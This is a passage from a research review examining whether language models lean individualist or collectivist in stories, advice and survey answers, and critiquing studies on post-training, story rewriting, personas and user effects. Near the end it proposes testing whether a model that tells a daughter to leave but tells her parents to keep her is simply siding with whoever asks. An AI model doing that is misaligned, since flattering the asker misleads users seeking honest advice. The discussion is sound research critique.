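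Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 gave uniformly cheerful answers on tasks about emotions, which they attribute to training on human feedback. If they are right, the same training might help explain why so many machine-written stories end happily. But they did not test either model before this training, so their explanation is conjecture.

### Post-training and values

None of those studies measured which values a story favors. The closest experiment, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025), followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

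Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and the example answers determined its direction. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. So two companies could start with the same base model and end up with different default answers.

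Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimization usually changed the models' positions much less, although some changes were substantial. One method, for example, raised the probability of supporting action on climate change by 0.27. The researchers explain that the effect is usually weaker because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference optimization could reshape the model's positions.

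Together with *Mind the Gap*, this suggests that fine-tuning may set the values in stories and DPO may make the stories more alike. That is speculative, because the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody seems to have tracked how a model treats family duty from one training stage to the next.

The mathematics of preference training shows how a small difference in ratings could still produce a strong lean. A common method increases the reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier behavior, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that stories in which a daughter leaves home earn a reward Δ (delta) higher than otherwise similar stories in which she stays. If training reaches its optimum, then:

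new odds of leaving = old odds × e^(Δ ÷ β)

Suppose she leaves in 60% of stories before this training, or odds of 1.5. If Δ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and she leaves in 92% of stories afterward. If Δ is 0, she still leaves in 60%, which matches Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of why standard datasets change so little. These numbers are illustrative, and real training usually stops short of the optimum.

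Stories can also become more alike without any change in this percentage. If endings with a village festival earn a higher reward, nearly every story might have one, whether or not the daughter leaves. But a preference for familiar stories could affect the lean indirectly, by slightly raising the reward for the most common kind of ending. If the daughter usually leaves home, leaving then becomes even more common, although nobody preferred it for being individualist. In a model that usually has the daughter stay, the same preference would make the stories more collectivist.

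Pretraining is the hardest stage to test. Lu and colleagues attribute their results to cultural patterns in the training text, and Segerer suggests that Chinese text puts more emphasis on harmony and modesty. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study varied the training text. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different collections of stories. This is expensive, but the University of Bergen project plans something similar.

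Testing the reward models would take far fewer resources. Researchers could write pairs of stories that differ only in whether the daughter leaves or stays, with both endings equally well written, and have several reward models score them. The average difference in score would estimate Δ. If it were close to zero, any individualist lean would be more likely to come from the example answers or the pretraining text.

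## Asking for a more individualist or more collectivist story

A user who dislikes a model's default can ask for a more individualist or more collectivist story. The main test of such requests on stories is the rewriting experiment in *From We to Me*. Patil and colleagues found that a plain request changed the scores a lot, and that a more elaborate method usually changed them more. But the comparison was biased toward the elaborate method, and a higher score did not always mean a successful rewrite.

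### A plain request and a guided one

GPT-4o, Grok-4, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the 118 stories from the questionnaire's test set, whose labels are partly in doubt. They made collectivist stories more individualist and individualist stories more collectivist.

The plain request was a zero-shot instruction, with no examples or further guidance: "Make the following story more individualistic", or "collectivistic". The guided method uses abduction, which means reasoning backward from a result to whatever would explain it. It works as follows:

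1. A model rates each passage on the questions for the target orientation.
2. A program learns from the labeled stories which ratings are typical of the target group.
3. The program picks a few features and passages to change so that the story would fit that pattern.
4. A model rewrites only those passages.
5. The cycle runs three times, and the method keeps the version with the highest median score.

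For example, to make Ruth's festival story more collectivist, the program might pick the scene in which she faces the council alone, and the model might rewrite it so that her neighbors go with her.

The published prompt for the fourth step contains the story and the chosen passage, but not the feature the program picked. If this is the whole prompt, the guidance specifies where to make changes but not what to change. Much of the benefit could then come from rewriting one passage at a time. Having the model rewrite randomly chosen passages would test this.

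### How far the scores moved

The table gives the average increase in a story's median score on the questions for the target orientation, as a percentage of the original score:

| Model | Toward individualism: plain | Toward individualism: guided | Toward collectivism: plain | Toward collectivism: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.73% | 97.12% | 75.00% | 95.39% |
| Grok-4 | 61.50% | 94.33% | 86.63% | 97.32% |
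| Llama-4 | 45.76% | 46.54% | 71.43% | 85.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.79% | 71.91% | 87.67% | 73.68% |

Guidance helped GPT-4o most, especially when it was asked for a more individualist story. It made almost no difference to Llama-4 on that request, and DeepSeek-R1 did better without it when asked for a more collectivist story.

The comparison favored the guided method because it kept the best of three versions, chosen by the same score reported in the results, while the plain request got one attempt. Suppose a rewrite is equally likely to score 3, 4 or 5. A single attempt averages 4, but the best of three independent attempts averages 4.67. For a story that started at 2, the gain would rise from 100% to 133% with no improvement in the method. Each guided version builds on the last, so the three are not independent, but picking the best still helps. As published, the procedure also compares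 the rewrites with the original, so it can keep the original if every change lowers the score.

The guided method also used the questionnaire to plan its changes, whereas the plain request did not include the questions. A fairer test would add the 20 questions to the plain request and allow three attempts.

Rating single passages adds another risk, because the judge has to give every passage a number, even a description of a dinner table that may have nothing to do with duty or self-reliance. Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, found a similar problem when three models labeled 300 Nepali YouTube comments for views on migration, including individualist or collectivist values. When the models had to label every comment, they agreed with one another more than three native speakers did (kappa 0.72 against 0.55), but they also assigned views to the 39% of comments that the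 native speakers judged to express none. Letting the models answer "none" removed most of these errors.

The average scores are probably more reliable than the score of any one rewrite. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that models' ratings correlate strongly with human ratings when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly when rating individual stories.

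### Is collectivism the easier direction?

Patil and colleagues conclude that all the models were better at making stories collectivist than individualist. With the plain request, the average gain across the four models was 80% toward collectivism and 48% toward individualism. With guidance, the gap was smaller (88% and 77%), and GPT-4o did slightly better toward individualism.

Percentage gains depend heavily on the starting score, however:

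| Starting median | Gain if the rewrite scores 4 | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 150% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |

The two groups of stories started at different distances from their targets. GPT-4o had rated nine of the 28 collectivist originals as individualist and six as neutral, but only two of the 90 individualist originals as neutral and none as collectivist. Suppose that stories on the expected side started at 2, neutral ones at 3 and those already on the target side at 4. If every rewrite then scored 4, the average gain would be 54% toward individualism and 99% toward collectivism. The models would seem much better at writing collectivist stories even though they reached the same score in both directions.

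Something similar seems to have happened in a separate check of how many features to change. The guided method reached the maximum score of 5 toward collectivism, 150% above the original and 25% above the plain request, so the original must have scored 2 and the plain rewrite 4. The reported gains toward individualism were 66% and 25%, which fit scores of 3 for the original, 4 for the plain rewrite and 5 for the guided one. If so, the rewrites scored the same in both directions, and only the originals differed.

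The percentages also depend on where the scale begins. On a scale of 1 to 5, a rise from 2 to 4 is a gain of 100%, but the same answers scored from 0 to 4 would rise from 1 to 3, a gain of 200%. Reporting the starting score, the final score and the difference in points would avoid both problems. So would leaving out the nine stories that were already individualist, which Patil and colleagues count as successfully transformed.

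The models may still find one direction easier, but these percentages cannot show it.

### How much of the original is left

A model could get a perfect score by throwing the story away and writing a new one. To measure drift from the original, Patil and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the distributions are the shares of each word in the two texts:

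KL divergence = sum over all words of P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

P(x) is word x's share of the rewrite and Q(x) is its share of the original. The result is 0 if every word has the same share in both texts, and it grows as the shares diverge. The researchers give every word a tiny extra weight to avoid dividing by zero when a word is missing from the original.

Words that appear only in the rewrite therefore count heavily. If "girl" makes up 1% of the original and 2% of the rewrite, it adds 0.02 × ln 2, or 0.014. If "community" makes up 1% of the rewrite and is missing from the original, where the extra weight gives it a share of, say, 0.001%, it adds 0.01 × ln 1,000, or 0.069.

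By this measure, GPT-4o's guided rewrites were closer to the original stories than its plain-request rewrites, by 40.4% when it wrote toward individualism and 36% when it wrote toward collectivism. Guidance kept Llama-4's individualist rewrites 49.16% closer to the originals but barely raised its scores. DeepSeek-R1's plain collectivist rewrites scored higher than its guided ones but lost 39.1% more of the original by this measure.

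This advantage is largely built into the method. The guided prompt included an instruction to leave the rest of the story alone, and typically only about a third of the text needed rewriting. The plain request had no such instruction, and adding "change as little as possible" might have narrowed the gap.

KL divergence also ignores word order. "The girl saved the village" and "The village saved the girl" have a divergence of 0, even though the hero changes from one person to a community. Patil and colleagues describe the measure as semantic similarity, but it compares only vocabulary.

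### Did the Little Match Girl survive?

Patil and colleagues illustrate the collectivist rewrites with "The Little Match Girl". In Andersen's story, the girl sees a roast goose by the light of a match, but in the guided version she sees an entire community enjoying "collective unity and mutual support".

The ending changes more drastically. Andersen's girl sits dead in a corner with red cheeks and a smile. In the guided version, the community has gathered around her, "forming a circle of warmth and unity", and the passage no longer mentions her death. The setting and many of the words remain, but the community now helps the girl, whereas Andersen's story is about a child whom nobody helped.

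The rewritten sentence does not quite work either, because it still begins "But in the corner, leaning against the wall", which described the girl in the original but now seems to describe the community. Changing one passage at a time risks errors like this.

In the plain version, people wake on New Year's Day, find that the girl has died of cold and gather around her, moved by the sight. Patil and colleagues mark this as a failure because it preserves individualism. But this version keeps the death that gives the tale its force, and a reader could take it as a criticism of a community that came too late and failed in its duty to her.

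The guided version is a clear case of warm collectivism. Everyone is loving, but nobody has an obligation or gives anything up. In a rewrite based on duty, an aunt who can barely feed her own children might take the girl in because the girl is her dead sister's child. Such a story might score lower on collectivism than the guided version, because few of the collectivist questions are about duty.

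The example in the other direction is the charity report about Nicaragua's Warrior Women. In the original, the women thank the charity's staff for giving them the chance to learn. In the guided version, one woman says she is proud of her own determination and that her "drive and ambition" allowed her to learn. The plain version names a single heroine, Andria, but keeps the thanks. Replacing the staff's help with the woman's ambition goes further than changing "we" to "I", because it changes the account of what happened and not only the emphasis.

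### Giving the model a persona

A user can also tell the model what kind of person to be, instead of asking for a certain kind of text. In an early test, reported in *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Gemini Pro and Llama 2 that they were people who attached "extremely more importance" to individualism or to collectivism. The individualist persona valued personal achievement and rights, and the collectivist one valued relationships and loyalty. These models are now obsolete, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

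The models then rated their agreement with eight individualist and nine collectivist statements from 1 to 9, answering each one 100 times. ChatGPT's average scores before and after receiving a persona were:

| Language | Persona | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Individualist | 7.00 → 8.49 | 7.37 → 3.41 |
| French | Individualist | 6.67 → 8.75 | 7.08 → 1.39 |
| German | Individualist | 7.75 → 8.73 | 7.54 → 3.34 |
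| Chinese | Collectivist | 7.66 → 4.15 | 7.54 → 8.57 |
| Korean | Collectivist | 7.46 → 4.14 | 8.06 → 8.49 |
| Japanese | Collectivist | 7.89 → 4.84 | 7.74 → 8.59 |

Agreement with the persona's own values rose by 1.15 points on average, while agreement with the opposing values fell by 3.96. Dong and colleagues compare this to the way people can reject outsiders more strongly than they favor their own group.

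A simpler explanation is that the scores had more room to fall than to rise. Scores for both kinds of values started at about 7.5, so they could rise by only 1.5 points but fall by 6.5. The rise was about three-quarters of the largest possible rise, and the fall was about three-fifths of the largest possible fall.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers fits this explanation. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a Republican persona and had it rate political statements from −3 to 3. Its agreement with Republican statements rose from −1.53 to 0.90, and its agreement with Democratic ones fell from 2.43 to −0.54. Each change was a little over half the largest possible, so the persona affected both sets of ratings about equally when both had room to move on the scale.

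Neither experiment involved fiction, but they add a reason to score rewritten stories on both sets of questions. A model asked for more individualism might mostly remove obligations and neighbors without giving the hero stronger wishes.

### Newer tests

Recent models can adopt either orientation, at least in short texts. Nyachhyon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash answer six questions about migration as each of six Nepali personas, producing 108 comments. Three native speakers judged the comments without knowing the intended persona. They recognized the intended value orientation in 68.5% of the comments for individualist personas and 70.4% of those for collectivist personas.

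This test avoided the problem of starting scores and showed no sign that collectivism is easier. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points in favor of collectivism to 17 in favor of individualism, so a moderate advantage either way is still possible. The personas also differed in their emotions and their reasons for migrating or staying.

The models had more trouble combining instructions. Only a third of the comments matched the persona's stance on migration, main motive, values and mood all at once. A user who asks for a sad, duty-based story about a son who regrets emigrating may therefore get only some of these elements.

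Some models may not respond to a persona at all. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used personas based on two groups of moral values, called individualizing and binding. The personas strongly shifted the answers of three models that had passed the questionnaire's attention checks, but did not change the answers of the models that had failed them.

Tests on stories are harder to find. Bhatt and colleagues used only zero-shot prompts and left more detailed ones to future work. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a more detailed design, with 40 personas for each of five African communities and 28 attributes per persona. Models use these personas to write short illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Members of the communities then evaluate the stories for cultural fit, but not for whether the individual or the group comes first.

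Researchers can also change the model's internal activity as it writes, rather than the prompt. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) do this with a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates the activity into many features, each ideally linked to one concept. They look for features that are active in one kind of text but not in its opposite, then add or subtract a multiple of a feature to strengthen or weaken it. They mainly study personality, but they also give examples of answers shifted toward individualism and toward collectivism. Applying this method to stories could show whether a small adjustment changes who makes the decisions before it changes the ending.

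### Who would use the rewriting method

Patil and colleagues say possible uses include diplomacy, information operations, journalism, social science and law. They assume that a message works better when it fits the audience's view of the world. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work through a project called CONNECT, and the paper mentions a provisional patent application from June 2026.

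Arizona State University's Center on Information and Narrative Complexity describes CONNECT as a way to "modulate narratives tailored to specific audiences" and improve strategic communication. Joshua Garland, who co-authored the paper and directs the center, lists a DARPA grant of $684,000 for the project. The center says its mission is to detect and reduce the effects of foreign influence campaigns, but a method that adapts a message to an audience could help people run such campaigns as well as counter them.

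Patil and colleagues' published results do not show whether a rewritten story persuades anyone. For journalism and diplomacy, accuracy is a more immediate concern. If a newspaper printed the individualist version of the Warrior Women's report, it would attribute to a real farmer a boast she never made. The change would improve the story's questionnaire score, and KL divergence would measure only the difference in wording.

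## The same question in questionnaires and advice, and effects on users

Most research on the cultural values of language models uses surveys or requests for advice rather than stories. A model that favors the individual in surveys, advice and fiction probably leans toward individualism in general, while one that does so only in advice may be following the conventions of that genre. Other experiments have tested whether using a model changes what people write or value.

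### Western answers and neutral ones

The first results came from models that are now obsolete. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that Johnson and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 summarize texts whose values conflicted with those of the US population, and that the summaries reflected an American perspective. Benkler and colleagues (2023) asked text-davinci-003, another early OpenAI model, six World Values Survey questions and reported a WEIRD moral bias.

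*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) gave ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The 332,640 answers changed with both the language and the perspective, but all the models remained biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a culture in the prompt brought the answers closer to those of its people than asking in its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt.

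The models also gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, but progressive ones on issues such as social tolerance. Neutral answers make it hard to say which country a model resembles. Suppose people in one country average 3.2 on a five-point question and people in another average 4.5. A model that answers 3 to everything will seem to share the first country's values, even though 3 is the neutral answer.

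*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found the same problem when models answered on behalf of named countries. Their answers for all the countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. The study therefore considers both how close a model's answers for a country are to the real survey results and how much they differ from the global average.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with European and world surveys. The judgments varied with the language but did not reproduce the moral differences between countries.

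The choice of questions can also affect a study's results. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* concluded that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their home countries. It started with 281 statements from a debating website, but its main comparison used only those on which the two groups of models disagreed. If the groups had agreed on 250 statements, the comparison would have covered only the other 31.

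### When the layout changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether these surveys measure a stable property of a model. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the layout, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between people in the 15 countries they studied.

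A second experiment tested preferences less directly. GPT-4o rewrote 100 job application letters in an individualist tone and in a collectivist one, and the five models rated the two versions. Their preferences changed significantly with the role Khan and colleagues gave them (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) and with the number of points on the rating scale. Asking for reasons had no significant effect, and neither did having the models rate each letter separately instead of comparing the two versions.

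Forcing a model to choose can create a preference that would not otherwise appear. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they offered no neutral option, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

The ending of a story can force a model to choose in the same way. If the model has no strong preference, small details of the prompt could determine the ending. A lean toward individualism or collectivism found with a few prompts might then disappear with others.

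Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer like people from particular countries. Even with prompts optimized for the task, the average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 1.94 times the distance between the answers of people in different countries. So real Nigerians' answers would usually be a better guide to Japanese opinion than a model told to answer as a Japanese person. Khan and colleagues do not consider cultural surveys of models fundamentally invalid, but they recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance and try to overturn their own results.

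### Advice on ten dilemmas

Advice is closer to fiction than survey answers are, because the model writes freely about a person in a difficult situation. An early study, *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024), tested advice on choices that reflected Hofstede's dimensions. According to the summary in the debate-statement study, the models could tell opposing values apart but did not apply them consistently, even when the prompt named a country.

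Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata's *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* is a more recent audit, run in early 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered ten dilemmas that ended with "What should I do?" The people in them were:

- a student who hates the degree their parents went into debt for;
- a woman whose husband wants her to give up her career;
- an employee who is sure a manager's decision is wrong;
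- someone whose family has chosen a spouse for them;
- a parent in an unhappy marriage;
- an eldest child with a job offer abroad and aging parents at home;
- someone whose family opposes therapy;
- someone whose big professional event clashes with a religious one;
- a patient who disagrees with a doctor;
- someone who has discovered that a relative is harming people.

The audit covered the United States and nine other countries under four conditions. Two LLM judges rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings:

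| Language of the prompt | Country named? | Users' countries | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | United States | 4.23 |
| Local | No | The other nine | 3.94 |
| Local | Yes | The other nine | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | The other nine | 3.71 |

Ten dilemmas and three models give 30 answers for the United States and 810 for the other countries. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, and their instructions named the user's country, which could have affected their ratings.

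To check whether the advice suited each country, Jeripity Venkata matched every dilemma with a World Values Survey question and converted the country's average answer to the 1-to-5 scale used for the advice. The advice scored an average of 0.76 points higher than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata interprets as an individualist bias. The average gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

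The gap was largest for the dilemmas about a woman's career (1.85) and an arranged marriage (1.78). The two exceptions to the pattern were advice about challenging a manager, which scored 0.26 below the anchors, and advice to Japanese users, which scored 0.43 below. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned caution from professional advice and picked up an outdated image of Japan from English-language media.

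### What the anchors measure

These conclusions are only as good as the anchors, which have serious problems. The first is that most of the question numbers do not match the topics that the audit gives for them. The IHSN Survey Catalog, a public index of survey data, lists the questions from the same wave of the World Values Survey:

| Question | Topic in the audit | Topic in the catalog | Dilemmas it anchors |
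|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in life | Therapy, religious event |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child, harmful relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Degree, manager, doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Woman's career |

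Only religion matches. The catalog lists obedience as Q17 and divorce as Q185.

Jeripity Venkata may have used the right answers and printed the wrong question numbers, but the anchors look more like answers to the questions that the catalog lists under those numbers. The anchors for "divorce", for example, are 1.00 for Nigeria, 2.35 for Germany, 2.39 for India and 5.00 for Japan. This would be a strange ranking for attitudes to divorce. It makes more sense for respect for authority, since 91% of Nigerian respondents said that more of it would be a good thing and 81% of Japanese respondents said that it would be a bad thing. If the anchors do come from the wrong questions, the largest gap in the audit comes from comparing advice about a woman's career with trust in universities.

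The second problem is how the audit converted the answers. Its stated formula is:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (average answer − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Several anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, and the audit says that these countries' averages fall at the ends of the response scale. But a country's average could be that extreme only if everyone there who answered the question gave the same extreme answer.

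The catalog's counts show that they did not. On Q45, 1,121 Nigerians chose "good thing" (coded 1), 103 chose "don't mind" (2) and 10 chose "bad thing" (3), for an average of 1.10. In the Japanese survey, the counts were 25, 226 and 1,091, for an average of 2.79. Here are the anchors that the formula gives for these two cases and for German confidence in universities:

| Country and question | Average answer | Anchor from the formula | Anchor in the audit |
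|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, Q45 | 1.10 (scale of 1–3) | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Japan, Q45 | 2.79 (scale of 1–3) | 4.59 | 5.00 |
| Germany, Q75 | 1.97 (scale of 1–4) | 2.30 | 2.09 |

These averages don't use the weights that survey researchers apply to make a sample more representative. Weighting could change the averages slightly, but it could not move Nigeria's to exactly 1 or Japan's to exactly 3.

The most likely explanation is that the audit stretched the results so that the country with the lowest average got 1 and the one with the highest got 5. Some questions have no 1.00 or no 5.00 among the ten countries, so the calculation may have included other countries. Stretching can turn a small difference into a large one. If national averages ranged only from 2.0 to 2.5 on a four-point question, the lowest and highest countries would still get anchors of 1 and 5.

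It also limits which results are possible. Japan's anchor is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, and advice can score at most 5, so the models could not have been more individualist than Japan on those four. Jeripity Venkata tested the Japanese result by leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, and the gap grew from −0.43 to −0.48, but two of the seven remaining dilemmas still had anchors of 5.00.

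Correcting the stretch on Q45 alone would only shrink Japan's gap to about −0.35, so the choice of questions probably matters more. Japan looks highly individualist in the audit largely because its people oppose greater respect for authority and see religion as having little importance. Those answers don't show what advice they would give an eldest child with aging parents.

Even the right questions would not fully solve this, because survey answers and ratings of advice are on different scales. If people in a country average 2.3 on a question about divorce, a judge would not necessarily rate their advice 2.3. A better benchmark would be advice written by people in each country on the same ten dilemmas and rated by the same judges.

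### Which comparisons survive

Without reliable anchors, the audit cannot show that the advice is 0.76 points more individualist than local values, or that Japan is an exception. The audit also reports that the gap is largest for Nigeria (1.85) and India (0.82), but subtracting its own average anchors from its average scores gives larger gaps for Russia (1.19), China (1.16) and Brazil (0.89) than for India.

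Comparisons that use only the original scores are unaffected. One of them shows what happens when a user writes in the local language and adds a sentence such as "I am from India":

| Country | Country not named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | −0.53 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | −0.45 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | −0.40 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | −0.27 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | −0.22 |
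| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | −0.11 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | −0.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | +0.05 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | +0.17 |

Naming the country made the advice noticeably more collectivist for five or six of the nine countries. Each score averages only 30 answers, so the smaller changes could be chance. A score of about 3 means the judges considered the advice balanced. India's users got the most collectivist advice in the audit, yet Jeripity Venkata lists India as one of the two countries with the greatest individualist bias.

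The Nigerian results also provide a rough check on whether knowing a user's country influenced the judges. Nigerians who did not name their country sent the same English prompts as Americans, so the main difference was what the judges knew about the user. The average scores were 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, which suggests that knowing the country made little difference here, though it could have mattered more for a country with a stronger stereotype.

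The differences between models also hold, because all three had the same anchors. Gemini's advice scored 0.43 points lower than Claude's and 0.46 points lower than GPT-5.4's.

Part of the result about managers does too. Adding the average anchors back to the gaps gives a score of about 3.1 for that dilemma, compared with 4.3 for the woman's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage. The advice about the manager was the least individualist of the ten, but it was balanced rather than collectivist. Caution may not show deference here, since the prompt says that objecting openly could seriously damage the employee's career.

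One of the judges, DeepSeek-V3, also rated how much the advice emphasized personal autonomy. Its average scores were 4.37 for Gemini and above 4.6 for the other two models. Its average score for family, 2.77, is hard to interpret. The audit takes it to mean that the models played down family obligations, but the printed instructions define low scores as collectivist, which would mean roughly the opposite.

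The dilemmas may have encouraged individualist advice. Jeripity Venkata describes them as symmetrical, but the student feels "suffocated every day", and the wife says she does not want to give up her career. A good friend in almost any country might take those feelings seriously. Prompts in which the wife is torn, or already leaning toward leaving her job, would show whether the models favor autonomy or support what the user seems to want.

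Ten dilemmas are also a small sample. The audit estimates that 27% of the variation in the gaps came from differences between dilemmas. If we treat this as ρ in the formula for effective sample size, the 840 answers are equivalent to about 36 independent ones for generalizing to other dilemmas. When the audit allowed for answers sharing a dilemma or country, the test statistic for Claude's gap fell from 10.8 to between 3.9 and 6.8. The gap was still statistically significant, but a bad anchor could also produce a significant gap.

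### Why advice and stories might differ

The three models' advice puts personal autonomy first, while the small-town stories end with a restored community. These results may be compatible, so they don't necessarily mean that models are individualist when they give advice and collectivist when they write stories.

The dilemmas set a personal wish against an obligation, which the small-town plot seldom does. A model that generally prefers people to follow their own wishes would show that preference when someone asks whether to leave a marriage. It could still write about a woman who happily moves back to her hometown, because nobody is forcing her to. If this explanation is right, stories based on the ten dilemmas should also favor autonomy.

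A second possibility is that advice and fiction have different conventions. Someone asking for advice describes their own distress, and their parents or husband aren't there to give their side. Jeripity Venkata points out that much published advice, such as self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is strongly individualist. A storyteller has to deal with every character in the plot, and many familiar stories end in reconciliation. So the same model might advise an eldest daughter to take a job abroad but write a story in which she stays.

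The difference could also come from the use of different models. gpt-4o-mini wrote the small-town stories, while three more capable models released later wrote the advice. Nobody seems to have had one model write both and scored them the same way, so even the contrast between stories and advice is uncertain.

To test these explanations, researchers could turn each dilemma into a request for a story and ask the same model for both. Here are some invented results for the eldest daughter, showing how often she leaves:

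| Model | Pieces of advice to leave, out of 100 | Stories in which she leaves, out of 100 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 78 | A general preference for autonomy |
| Model B | 80 | 35 | Different conventions for advice and stories |

Another test would have the parents ask for advice: "Our eldest daughter has been offered a job abroad, but we need her help at home. What should we do?" A model that favors autonomy should encourage them to let her go. A model that advises the daughter to leave but advises the parents to ask her to stay is siding with whoever is asking. The distinction matters for fiction, where there is no user with a problem to side with.

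### Effects on people who use models

A model's lean matters more if it changes its users. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha of Cornell University tested this by having 118 people from India and the United States complete writing tasks related to their cultures, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians', and led the Indians to write in a more Western style.

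The experiment is relevant to anyone who writes fiction with a model's help, since the suggestions affected what participants wrote as well as how they wrote it. But Western style is not the same as individualism. The study also does not show whether the participants' own values changed, because it compared only their writing.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly. They recruited 200 American adults and randomly assigned 50 to each of four groups. Three groups talked with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The fourth read a fixed text combining points from all three models and could not reply to it.

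Each person worked through three dilemmas adapted from real Reddit posts:

- whether to take a better job in another city when a partner likes the current one;
- whether a young man should become a personal trainer or study law for his family's reputation;
- whether a 23-year-old should move out of a struggling household and leave a younger sibling with a learning disability.

For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then rated from 1 to 6 how similar they were to the people in 19 short descriptions. They did the first and third dilemmas without a model. Before writing advice on the second, they either talked with a model for up to ten minutes or read the fixed text. Rahman and colleagues had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

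The main measure was personal focus minus social focus. Personal focus combines openness to change with self-enhancement (values such as achievement and power). Social focus combines tradition and security with concern for others. A score of 0 means the two have equal weight. A higher score is similar to a more individualist orientation, although the measure does not cover duties to particular people.

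The table shows how much more each group moved toward personal focus than the group that read the fixed text. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation of scores at the start:

| Model | Difference after the conversation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

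All three differences were statistically significant. They came mainly from higher self-enhancement scores, while raw ratings of concern for others changed little. The conversations seem to have made personal success more important to people without making them much less caring.

The shift was short-lived. By the end of the third dilemma, which took most people about six minutes, the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant. The scores of the three conversation groups had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the comparison group's had risen by 0.11. The experiment lasted a single session, so it cannot show whether frequent conversations would have a lasting effect.

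The cause is also uncertain. People who talked with a model spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text. Rahman and colleagues note that the extra time and reflection could have contributed to the shift. They also suggest that it may reflect the models' WEIRD values, but they did not score the models' messages for individualism. To help separate these explanations, a study could add one group that discusses the dilemma with another person for the same amount of time, and another that talks with a model instructed to raise family duties as often as personal goals.

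A brief effect could still matter if someone makes a decision before it fades. A person who asks a chatbot about moving abroad for a job may accept the job while the effect lasts. A bedtime story rarely comes just before such a decision, so its influence would probably depend more on repetition.

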